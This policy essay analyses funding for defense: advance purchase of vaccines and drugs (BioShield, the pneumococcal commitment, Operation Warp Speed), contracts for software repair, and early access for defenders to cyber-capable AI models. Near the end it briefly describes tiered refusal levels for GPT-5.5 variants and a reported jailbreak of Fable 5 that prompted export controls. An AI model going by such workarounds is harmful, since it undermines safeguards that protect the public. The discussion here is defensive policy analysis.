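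Small companies will feel these costs most. If complying with a rule costs €50,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in €500,000, but only 0.05% for one that takes in €100 million. Januschewsky, who builds software alone, argues that the new product liability rules matter more to small Austrian software makers than the AI Act does. The Cyber Resilience Act makes a minor concession by exempting small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning.

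Exempting small companies from more of the rules would be risky, because a tiny company can write software that runs in millions of devices. It would be better to keep the rules and make compliance cheaper, for example by giving small makers free scans and standard forms. Clinton makes a similar point about small infrastructure operators, who he says lack capital rather than will. Fining a water utility that can't afford repairs mainly takes away money it could have spent on them.

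## Buying medical countermeasures before an outbreak

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm they might cause, but it doesn't encourage anyone to develop a drug for a disease that may never appear. Since 2004, governments and donors have tried to create that incentive by promising to buy vaccines and drugs in advance. Some of these promises helped protect millions of people and others produced nothing, so they are a useful guide for anyone who wants to pay for defensive AI the same way.

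### Why a valuable drug can lose money

Suppose a drug against a rare pathogen would cost $300 million to develop. The pathogen has a 10% chance of appearing, in which case the company would sell $1 billion worth of the drug. Leaving aside production costs, its expected revenue is only $100 million. It will develop the drug only if somebody guarantees a payment *G* such that

*G* + 10% × $1 billion ≥ $300 million,

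so *G* must be at least $200 million. If the drug would prevent $50 billion of harm in an outbreak, its expected benefit to society is $5 billion, more than 16 times the cost of development. But the company's calculation stays the same, because it earns revenue from sales and not from the harm it prevents. If the guaranteed payment bought enough doses for the whole outbreak, there would be no emergency sales, and *G* would have to cover the full $300 million.

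The company also has to worry about the price it will get in an emergency. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores made 22 Americans ill, five of whom died. The German company Bayer held the patent on Cipro, then the only drug approved for inhaled anthrax. The US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to override the patent unless Bayer lowered its price. According to KFF Health News' *Bayer Agrees to Sell Cipro to Federal Government*, Bayer agreed to supply 100 million tablets at 95 cents each instead of $1.83, with options for more at 85 and 75 cents.

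An analyst at Lehman Brothers warned that such threats would deter drug companies from working on bioterrorism, but the industry's trade association said the case set no precedent. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthrax Cases Reshape Drug Price Debate*, the head of a generic drug maker estimated that Bayer still made 75 cents on each 95-cent pill. Bayer could also sell Cipro for ordinary infections. A company with a drug that treated only anthrax would have been much more exposed, because the emergency would have been its whole market.

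Economists call this a hold-up problem because the buyer can push the price down once a company has spent its money. If the company in the example expects the government to halve the price in an outbreak, its expected revenue falls to $50 million and it needs a guarantee of $250 million.

The example also assumes that the drug will work. Suppose it has only a 50% chance of working, and the company sells nothing if it fails. The government can use pull funding alone or combine it with push funding:

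| | Pull only | Push and pull |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays during development | Nothing | $150 million |
| Government guarantees if the drug works | $500 million | $200 million |
| Government's expected cost before any outbreak | $250 million | $250 million |
| Company's loss if the drug fails | $300 million | $150 million |

The expected cost is the same, but a small company may not be able to raise $300 million or survive losing it. Pull funding does, however, protect the government from paying for a hopeless project when the developer knows more about its chances than officials do.

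### Project BioShield and the VaxGen contract

After the anthrax letters, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act of 2004 to create a market for drugs and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The act set aside $5.593 billion for ten years of purchases. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could use this reserve fund to order a fixed quantity of a product at a fixed price, up to eight years before it expected the product to be ready. HHS could also stockpile products that regulators had not yet approved.

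The first big contract went to VaxGen, a small biotechnology company that had never brought a drug or vaccine to market. In November 2004, HHS agreed to pay it $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The existing vaccine required six doses over 18 months. HHS would pay for the new doses only on delivery. In December 2006, HHS cancelled the contract because VaxGen had missed a milestone.

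GAO's *Project BioShield* (2007), an investigation by Congress's auditors, found three main reasons for the failure:

- HHS bought too early. It was already paying VaxGen to develop the vaccine under a separate contract, which was due to run until October 2006 and included trials to find the right dose. But the purchase contract required 25 million doses within two years, by about November 2006. Officials told GAO they had been 80–90% confident of success, a figure based on their own impressions.
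- VaxGen accepted terms it knew it would probably not meet, although it lacked expertise in keeping vaccines stable and had few ways to raise more money.
- Nobody knew at the start what data regulators would require before allowing emergency use of the vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in 2005 and final guidance only in 2007, after the cancellation.

VaxGen had spent about $175 million of its own money, according to FAS's *Bush Administration cancels anthrax vaccine contract*. The government lost only about $2 million on the purchase contract, for security upgrades it had required. Pull funding had therefore protected taxpayers as intended, but it had not produced a new vaccine. Other biotechnology companies also came to doubt that the government could say clearly what it wanted.

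### BARDA and the cost of keeping a stockpile

In the same month as the cancellation, Congress allowed BioShield to pay up to half of a contract's value as the developer reached agreed milestones. Congress also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for the expensive late stages of development and manages BioShield's purchases. These changes moved the United States from pull funding toward a mixture of push and pull.

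The reserve fund moved the same way. Congress took back or redirected $2.291 billion of it, about 41%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. Roughly $1.8 billion of that went to BARDA to develop countermeasures. By the end of 2013, HHS had committed the remaining $3.3 billion, nearly all of it to these products:

| Threat | What the government bought | Cost |
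|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 28.75 million doses of the existing vaccine and 145,000 doses of two treatments | $1.45 billion |
| Smallpox | 24 million doses of a vaccine for people who can't safely take the older one, and 1.7 million doses of an antiviral drug | $1.09 billion |
| Botulism | 200,000 doses of antitoxin | $476 million |
| Radiation | About 5.9 million doses of four drugs | $235 million |
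| Nerve agents | 776,000 injectors, plus vials, of a drug that stops seizures | $58 million |

These purchases show that a guaranteed market can get products developed that have almost no other buyers. It is harder to tell whether the purchases made the country safer, because the attacks they were meant for have not happened. The smallpox vaccine was, however, useful against mpox, a related disease, in the 2022 outbreak.

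Stockpiles also cost money to maintain because drugs expire. GAO warned in 2007 that expiring anthrax vaccine could waste more than $100 million a year. It suggested sharing one stock with the military, which vaccinates its troops and could use the oldest doses first. The problem has grown with the stockpile. ASPR, the HHS agency that runs BARDA and the stockpile, estimates in its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) that restocking products first bought through BioShield will cost about $2.8 billion for 2025–2029. If the stockpile's budget is too small to take over buying a product that has no commercial market, the manufacturer may stop making it, and the public loses what it spent on development.

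ASPR estimates that the whole effort, from basic research to restocking, needs $66.9 billion over those five years, $33.5 billion more than it would get if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. The agencies that would receive the money drew up this list of needs without considering other uses for it. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that BARDA's share would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, and quotes Prashant Yadav, an expert on buying countermeasures, who said the budget lacked a cohesive plan. The president's request for 2027 would instead cut BARDA's main account from $1.05 billion to $654 million and BioShield's from $850 million to $725 million, according to ASPR's summary.

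### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known pull program bought a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was already killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Those countries' governments could not pay rich-country prices. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment, a promise to subsidize a vaccine that meets set standards if its maker accepts a price cap.

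Vaccines for the strains common in poor countries were already in late trials, so the donors mainly needed to get companies to build enough factories. A simple subsidy would have given companies little reason to build large ones. Suppose the fund paid $5 a dose and had enough money for 300 million doses. A company that could make 30 million doses a year would collect the whole fund in ten years. One that could make 100 million a year would collect it in three, so a larger factory would bring in the same amount of money sooner.

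The donors instead tied the money to capacity. A company that promised to supply *X* million doses a year for ten years secured this share of the fund:

*X* / 200 × $1.5 billion.

The 200 stood for the 200 million doses the countries were expected to need each year. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million, which entitled each to 15%, or $225 million. They received this money as a subsidy on their early sales, on top of a price of at most $3.50 a dose.

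*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the program had immunized more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. By 2018 the vaccine reached nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries, a higher share than in the rest of the world.

It is less clear how much of this the commitment caused. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design it, acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price. Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international alliance bought over a similar period without a commitment. In the eligible countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had risen as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal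 vaccine. This evidence is limited because it relies on one other vaccine, and the two differed in more than how donors paid for them. But the pneumococcal vaccine saves lives so cheaply that even a small chance that the commitment sped up its rollout would justify the program.

Activists also complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that companies need more than the cost of production, because they have to build factories and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price, although the 4% figure depends on what else the savings could buy. Both companies later stayed in the program at $2.90, so the donors could probably have paid at least one of them less.

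### Operation Warp Speed

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used both kinds of funding at once. In May 2020 it started Operation Warp Speed, which had committed more than $12 billion to vaccines by the end of that year. The program backed six candidates, two using each of three technologies, and paid companies to start manufacturing before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked.

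Paying for doses that may be thrown away can make sense when time is valuable. Suppose each of six vaccines independently has a 40% chance of success, and early production costs $1 billion for each. The chance that at least one works is 95%. On average 3.6 will fail, wasting $3.6 billion, but that loss is small if having a vaccine two months sooner is worth $50 billion.

The two fastest companies, Pfizer and Moderna, won FDA authorization a week apart in December 2020, on very different terms. Pfizer, which was large and rich, took no American money for development. It got a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, with payment due only after regulators authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. This pull funding was enough for a company that could carry the risk itself. Moderna, like VaxGen, had never brought a product to market. It received an order worth up to $1.5 billion for 100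 million doses, and also about $955 million for development, the kind of early support that VaxGen's purchase contract had lacked.

Of the other four vaccines, Johnson & Johnson's reached Americans in 2021 and Novavax's in 2022, and the FDA never authorized AstraZeneca's or the one from Sanofi and GSK. The program also missed its goal of 300 million doses by January 2021, when companies had supplied less than a quarter of that.

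People still argue about how much credit the program deserves. Pfizer's partner BioNTech had German government money, both leading vaccines drew on years of publicly funded research, and the pandemic created enormous demand even without purchase guarantees. Some vaccine would almost certainly have been developed without the program. Its clearest contribution was probably to make more doses available sooner, by paying for factories, supplies and trials before anyone knew which vaccines would succeed. The program is weaker evidence that governments can get companies to develop products for threats that haven't appeared yet, because by May 2020 the demand for a vaccine was already obvious to every company.

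### When the only buyer changes its mind

Moderna's later experience shows the risk of depending on one government. HHS awarded the company $176 million in July 2024 and another $590 million in January 2025 for vaccines against bird flu and other potential pandemic viruses. In May 2025, under a new administration, HHS withdrew the full $766 million (Fortune, 2025). Moderna announced the loss together with positive early trial results for the bird flu vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines*.

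In August 2025, HHS ended or cut back 22 more projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used mRNA, the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that such vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections like COVID and flu, and that the money would go to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. HHS let some final-stage contracts continue so that taxpayers' earlier investment would not be lost. Paul Offit, a vaccine expert at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision "just wrong", according to AJMC. AJMC also reports that the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez warned that companies might stop seeing the government as a reliable driver of innovation.

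Kennedy's reason doesn't fit the evidence well. The COVID vaccines continued to reduce severe illness and death, which is what a pandemic stockpile is mainly for, even though they became much less effective at preventing infection as the virus changed. A buyer must be able to stop paying for products that don't work, as HHS did with VaxGen. But VaxGen had missed a milestone in its contract, whereas the bird flu vaccine lost its funding while its results were encouraging.

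Companies will charge for this risk. If the developer in the opening example sees a one in four chance that the government will cancel before paying, the $200 million guarantee has to rise to about $267 million. Setting the money aside in advance helps, and drug developers have asked for this, but the BioShield fund was set aside in advance and still lost 41% of its money. The law is uncertain too. Many provisions of the main US preparedness law expired in September 2023, and Congress extended several of them only until September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

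Having several buyers is better protection. If three funders each had a one-in-four chance of withdrawing, independently of one another, all three would withdraw less than 2% of the time. Moderna found another funder for its bird flu vaccine when the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership, offered up to $54.3 million for late-stage trials. In return, BioPharma Dive reports, Moderna promised 20% of its production capacity to poorer countries in a flu pandemic. But CEPI's offer was only 7% of what HHS had withdrawn, so it could rescue one product but not the whole program.

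### Paying for AI-enabled biodefense

BioShield mostly bought a separate product for each threat. That approach gets harder as AI makes it easier to design pathogens, because defenders can't stockpile a drug for each one. Moulange points out in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that an attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect humans, not counting engineered ones, and that a pathogen spreads by itself while a vaccine doesn't.

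The alternative is to pay for the ability to design and make a countermeasure quickly once a threat appears. Suppose 20 pathogens each have an independent 2% chance of causing an outbreak in the next decade. Developing a $300 million drug for each would cost $6 billion, and any one of those drugs would probably never be used. But the chance of at least one outbreak is about 33%, so a single design and production system that could handle all 20 pathogens is much more likely to be used. ASPR's plan tends toward this approach, with about 65% of its estimated need going to emerging diseases and to technologies that work against many threats. A stockpile is still necessary for anthrax or nerve agents, because victims can't wait months for a treatment.

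Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and production took most of the next eleven months. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only days. AI could help more by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail in trials or by finding existing drugs to test, as it did with baricitinib for COVID.

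A funder should therefore pay companies for how quickly they can go from a new sequence to tested doses. For example, it could pay an annual fee for standing capacity, divided among companies by how many doses a month each commits to make, as in the pneumococcal program. Once a year, the funder could send the companies an unfamiliar but harmless sequence and time how long they take to get a small batch ready for testing. Companies that were too slow would lose part of the next year's fee.

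Detection needs different payment terms. A published warning is a public good, so a detection company has few ways to charge for it. If a government paid for each alert, it would get false alarms, and if it paid only for real outbreaks, the company might go years without income. The government could instead pay $10 million a year for AI analysis of sewage from a set of cities and airports, and test the company by secretly adding harmless genetic markers to 20 samples. It could fine the company $250,000 for each marker it missed, with a similar penalty for too many false alarms.

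Moulange considers detection unusually promising because some of it helps defenders without helping attackers. For example, tools that trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it could deter an attack. But he complains that researchers often release a biology tool and assume it will speed up vaccine development, without asking whether vaccine developers want or can use it. He recommends giving defenders early prototypes and running randomized trials to measure how much a tool helps them. A funder could give an AI design tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of vaccine teams, and buy it for everyone only if those teams worked measurably faster or better than the rest.

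Moulange would also like to see more startups in the field, because customers pay only for tools that help them. That is a good argument for pull funding where a buyer exists, but he notes that some defensive work has no market price, and drug companies choose what to develop based on the prices that do exist. He cites GSK, which spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then largely shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

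Most of the new private money is push funding, including the OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity grants that Zaremba described. Grants suit early research, but nobody has promised to buy the results at a scale close to BioShield's.

### Where software differs from a drug

A government can order a smallpox vaccine because it can specify what the vaccine must do, test it, and keep it in a freezer for years. Security software is harder to buy this way because attackers can adapt to it faster. A terrorist would need a laboratory, skill and time to make anthrax that resists treatment, but a criminal can test a malicious program against a commercial detector thousands of times a day and change the program until it gets through.

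Suppose an AI detector catches 90% of attacks when a government buys it, and loses a tenth of its remaining effectiveness each month as attackers adapt. After a year it will catch only about 25%. A stockpile of copies would therefore become useless much sooner than a stockpile of vaccine.

Software patches stay useful longer than detectors, but attackers may find the underlying flaws while the patches sit in a stockpile, so the government should pay to have patches installed immediately.

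Demand for computer security is also more certain. The drug company in the opening example had a 10% chance of finding customers, while attacks on computers happen every day and companies already spend heavily on defense. A promise to buy ordinary security tools would therefore often subsidize products that already sell well.

Spare equipment and a team ready to rebuild systems after a rare, very large attack are much closer to an anthrax vaccine than a threat detector is. Suppose hackers disabled the control systems of 300 water utilities at once. No single utility would keep enough engineers on hand to deal with that, and a security company can't stay in business if its customers may never call.

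### Contracts that would suit software

Funders could tie money for software repairs to capacity, as the pneumococcal program did for vaccines. Suppose they set aside $20 million a year to fix 2,000 serious flaws in open-source code, or $10,000 for each. A team that committed to 300 repairs would secure 15% of the fund, or $3 million, and receive it as maintainers accepted its patches. Part of each payment should go to the maintainer, whose time is the scarcest input. Funders could hold back another part until most of a sample of users had installed the patch, which would give the team a reason to make installation easy.

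Some teams paid for each repair would try to cheat. They could split one flaw into five, fix only trivial flaws, or plant new ones. An independent group should therefore choose the flaws and rate their severity before anyone is paid to fix them.

For detectors, a subscription makes more sense than a purchase. The buyer could test the detector every month against new attacks that the vendor hasn't seen, and pay $100,000 times the share it catches. If that share fell from 90% to 25%, the monthly fee would drop from $90,000 to $25,000, so the vendor would have a strong reason to keep the detector up to date.

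For recovery, a government could pay a team to be on call at all times and test it with surprise drills. If the team cost $8 million a year and had a 10% chance of being needed each year, each emergency would cost $80 million on average. That seems like a lot, but unlike vaccine in storage, the engineers could do useful work between emergencies, such as repairing open-source code or replacing old equipment at small utilities. GAO similarly wanted the military to use vaccine before it expired.

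Paris Peace Forum (2026) makes the related argument that research on AI and cybersecurity needs long-term capacity as well as answers within months. A three-year grant doesn't easily provide both, but a permanent team with money for urgent questions could. Grants for new tools, such as those IFP proposes, would still suit research whose results nobody can specify in advance.

Every contract should state what the government owes the developer if the government cancels. For example, the government could reimburse the developer's documented costs unless the developer had missed a milestone. Under that rule, HHS could still have dropped VaxGen without paying, because VaxGen had missed a milestone, but it would have had to reimburse a developer that was meeting its milestones.

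The contract also needs a way to change its tests. VaxGen struggled partly because regulators and officials settled their requirements after it had signed. Software buyers will have to change their requirements as attackers change their methods, but they can agree at the start on who sets the new tests, how often, and who pays for the extra work.

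## Giving defenders AI capabilities first

Grants, liability and purchase contracts change what a defense costs or earns. Governments and AI companies can also give new AI capabilities to people who repair software or track outbreaks before attackers get them. Withholding a model from everyone else for a few months takes no public money, but early access only gives defenders time, and many of them lack the money and staff to use that time.

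### Three versions of the idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). Under this strategy, societies delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. The order matters even if people eventually invent everything. A broad antiviral drug is far more useful if it exists before someone engineers a dangerous virus than if it arrives a year afterward. The strategy applies mainly to governments and other research funders, because they decide which projects get money first.

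Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, builds on the same principle. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that the pursuit of profit won't automatically produce the right technologies. Solar panels, for example, became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to fund research. Buterin also says that protection should not depend on handing power to a central authority, so he wants engineers to build tools that people can run and check for themselves, such as cheap air-quality testers and hardened operating systems.

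Developers can't easily charge for a tool that nobody controls, so Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) calls public-goods funding essential to its plan. In his latest funding method, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people are bad at judging what a single project is worth to humanity. AI models then make the comparisons that the jurors didn't have time for. This could direct money to an obscure software library that many popular programs rely on but donors would otherwise overlook.

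Differential access means giving defenders earlier, cheaper or fuller access to capabilities that already exist than the general public gets. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, coined the term in 2025. Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that AI developers promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. People without access can still benefit from the most dangerous capabilities, for example if a government runs the model itself and uses it to test hospitals' systems.

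| Idea | What it changes | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | What researchers invent first | Governments and research funders |
| Defensive accelerationism | What engineers build, and who controls it | Engineers, open-source communities and donors |
| Differential access | Who first uses a capability that already exists | AI companies, with help from governments |

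### How an access program works

A developer first has to choose which defenders get access. IAPS suggests asking how many people depend on an organization and whether it could use the model safely. Microsoft scores high on both. A water utility is just as critical to its customers but may have nobody to run the model. An independent researcher is less critical but can find flaws in widely used code. IAPS would give access to Microsoft and the utility first, with extra help for the utility, and then to the researcher. When Anthropic expanded access to Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026, it estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

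The developer then has to check that applicants are who they claim to be. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a program with three levels of access and illustrates them with a published flaw in React, software that many websites use. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working attack on the flaw and offers to help find affected systems instead. The model will write the attack for a vetted defender, who can use it to check that a patch works, but it still refuses to try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group that faces stricter checks, will also try the attack on a live website.

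GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable. OpenAI's vetting therefore mostly determines which requests the model refuses, whereas Anthropic at first let only participants in its program use Mythos Preview at all. Under either approach, someone who steals a defender's password could get the same access, so OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins for users of its most permissive models.

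Defenders also benefit from cheaper use of AI models. OpenAI gives credits to selected open-source maintainers. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) proposed that Congress create a one-time $500 million program of matching credits. If AI companies matched each federal dollar, the program would pay for $1 billion of model use.

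Credits don't guarantee that computing power will be available, though. After a large attack, thousands of utilities might want scans on the same day, when paying customers are already using most of a company's servers. A government could pay the company to reserve, say, 1% of its capacity for such emergencies, and the company could sell that capacity the rest of the time to customers who accept interruptions. An article in War on the Rocks also calls for a way to give qualified defenders access quickly during a major incident.

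The last step is general release. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organizations to about 200, it said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, but that no AI developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release. By June 12, according to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*, it had released Fable 5 to a wider audience but kept Mythos 5 under tighter control because of its hacking abilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, so the public could use a new model for other work while vetted defenders kept their advantage in security.

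### What a lead is worth

Suppose defenders get a model eight months before attackers have anything similar. The model finds 10,000 flaws in widely used software, and maintainers can repair 600 a month. When the lead ends, the number still open is

flaws found − (repairs per month × months of lead),

or 10,000 − (600 × 8) = 5,200.

| Change | Repairs before the lead ends | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
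| None | 4,800 | 5,200 |
| Lead doubles to 16 months | 9,600 | 400 |
| Repair rate doubles to 1,200 a month | 9,600 | 400 |
| Model finds 20,000 flaws, nothing else changes | 4,800 | 15,200 |

Doubling the repair rate has the same effect as doubling the lead and is much easier. Another 4,800 repairs would cost $9.6 million at the earlier rough figure of $2,000 each. To double the lead, a company would have to withhold the capability from everyone else for eight more months, and it can't stop a rival from releasing something similar.

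The last row shows why access without paid repair achieves so little. Giving maintainers a better scanner, or giving the same scanner to more people who only report flaws, adds to the list of flaws but doesn't get them fixed any faster. A better model does help if it writes usable patches or identifies the flaws that matter most. If 1,500 of the 10,000 flaws are severe, maintainers who start with those can fix them in two and a half months.

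Even these figures overstate the protection, because a repair protects users only after they install it. If installation takes two months, only the 3,600 repairs made in the first six months are installed in time, which leaves users exposed to 6,400 flaws.

In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon compare defenders wasting their lead to China's experience with COVID-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were less potent than mRNA vaccines and too few old people took them. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed. *Beyond Glasswing* proposes a government-backed program to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools those defenders can run, and deliver them.

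### How long leads last

Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread altogether.

Most estimates of defenders' head start in AI hacking capabilities are under a year. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, usually trail the leading models by about eight months. That is consistent with Anthropic's forecast that rivals to Mythos would appear in 6 to 12 months. CSIS reported that, according to most assessments, China either already had such capabilities or would develop them in slightly less than a year.

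Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and CSIS reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber could find similar flaws. Defenders kept their lead because OpenAI also restricted its most permissive version.

An open-weight model matters more, because nobody can vet its users or recall it once it has been downloaded. Ji and Lohn wrote in CyberScoop that early research suggested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might match Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models at cybersecurity. If so, the lead over freely available models lasted less than eight months. Criminals still need computing power and some skill to use such a model, so defenders' lead fades gradually after its release. Thieves can also shorten the lead by stealing a restricted model, and competitors can shorten it by training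 their own models on the restricted model's answers.

Attempts to keep technology secret have only ever worked for a limited time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the separation of secret from open science lasted "perhaps half a decade". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) predicts that restrictions on AI will become less feasible and effective over time, so society must also learn to withstand the capabilities it can't contain. A program designed for an eight-month lead should therefore still be useful if the lead is only four months. At 600 repairs a month, four months is enough to fix the 1,500 severe flaws but not most of the rest.

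### Whether a tool can favor defenders

Von Neumann also doubted that anyone could develop good technologies without the bad ones, because he thought the parts of technology and science were so intertwined that only stopping all progress would stop the harmful parts. OpenAI's React example supports this view, since a defender testing a patch and a criminal breaking into a website can use the same code.

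A tool that both sides can use may still help whoever has it first. Once users install a patch, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw against them, so a defender who finds it a month before attackers do can gain a lasting advantage. Some tools also favor defense more than others. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest concentrating on those that write patches, list an organization's machines or sort its alerts. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify but doesn't think this justifies ignoring the clear cases.

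Giving defenders an advantage is harder in biology than in software. Moulange points out that AI protein design can help make both vaccines and pathogens, and that a tool equally useful to both sides is not enough when attack is already easier than defense. Designing a vaccine early also doesn't make anyone immune, whereas a software patch takes effect as soon as users install it. In biology, there is therefore a stronger case for choosing what to develop first, as Bostrom proposed, than for giving defenders a short head start. Moulange recommends that developers ask, before they start, how long a rival country or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon.

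He also complains that people who design countermeasures may have the worst access to AI. Many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had not benefited from any special program at a major AI company. Vetting them should be easier than vetting thousands of software researchers, because there are fewer of them and many already have government clearances. The larger obstacle may be slow government computer systems and purchasing rules, which AI companies can't change.

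### Small defenders and large incumbents

Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle warns in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that access programs can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that infrastructure operators seemed less involved in the companies' programs than major technology firms were. OpenAI's program is more open because independent security professionals can apply.

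The indirect benefits usually cited for small organizations, which come through the software and security services they already use, don't help with a pump that a town has connected directly to the internet, or with old equipment whose maker has gone out of business.

For those problems, Ee and Kraprayoon recommend placing engineers inside hospitals and utilities, and training more of them through a national service program. They also cite UPGRADE, a program through which the US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One UPGRADE team is building digital copies of whole hospitals so developers can test repairs without endangering patients. This work is slow and expensive, and early access to a model replaces very little of it.

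Large companies may also gain a commercial advantage. If two security firms sell scanning to hospitals and only the larger one can use a restricted model for eight months, it can sign most of the hospitals to three-year contracts before its competitor has anything similar to offer. The competitor will still be at a disadvantage long after the model's general release.

AI companies can reduce this problem by publishing their entry rules, accepting any firm that meets them and setting a date for wider release. They could also require partners to share repairs to open-source code. These conditions don't remove the advantage completely, because a large firm will usually pass a security check sooner than a startup. Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to test whether a model is as powerful as its maker claims, as Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge.

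### The power of gatekeepers

A government order can suddenly end access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that export controls now applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order covered every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to exclude only foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for all customers.

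Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that, as the company understood it, the government issued the directive because officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders also do. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government had not published its order, so outsiders had little information beyond Anthropic's account.

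Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic planned to restore access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards. An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision to impose the controls and that the law did not require them to do so, according to S&P Global (2026).

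The order was meant to keep a capability from dangerous people, but it also took it from defenders, because customers went about 19 days without the models. A team that made 600 repairs a month and relied completely on the models would have lost about 380 repairs in that time. The real loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic's other models remained available.

In 2023, Buterin criticized plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it wisely. Differential access gives such power to AI companies, and export controls give it to officials. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that strict controls are very burdensome. Nuclear nonproliferation took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It worked as well as it did partly because bombs need enriched uranium,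 which is hard to make, whereas copying an open-weight model requires no rare material.

Supporters can reply that refusing to choose who gets a model first also harms people, since an unrestricted release gives it to criminals on the same day as hospitals. That justifies gatekeeping only if it is open and limited. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent and fair process set out in law. Ten days before the controls, President Trump had called for a 30-day review before release, which CSIS supports. Such a review would add to the defenders' lead if vetted defenders could use the model in the meantime. If they had to wait too, rivals would have a month to catch up.

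Buterin would spread the power more widely. If he thought liability rules were not enough, he would fit industrial AI hardware with chips that stop working unless three international bodies renew their approval every week. The bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, while people prepared. The approval would cover all such hardware or none of it, so no government could exempt its own military. This avoids favoring anyone, but defenders would lose computing power along with everyone else.

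### When early access corrects underinvestment

Early access does little to correct underinvestment if the recipient would have bought the model anyway and uses it only to protect itself. A large bank that uses the model to scan its own network eight months early avoids some losses, but it could have paid for that itself. Some attackers may then turn to a smaller bank outside the program.

Makers of operating systems and browsers need priority access because their repairs protect millions of people. They don't need free credits, since they have enough at stake to pay for the model themselves. Small utilities have old flaws and exposed equipment, so they would gain more from money and a visiting engineer than from early access.

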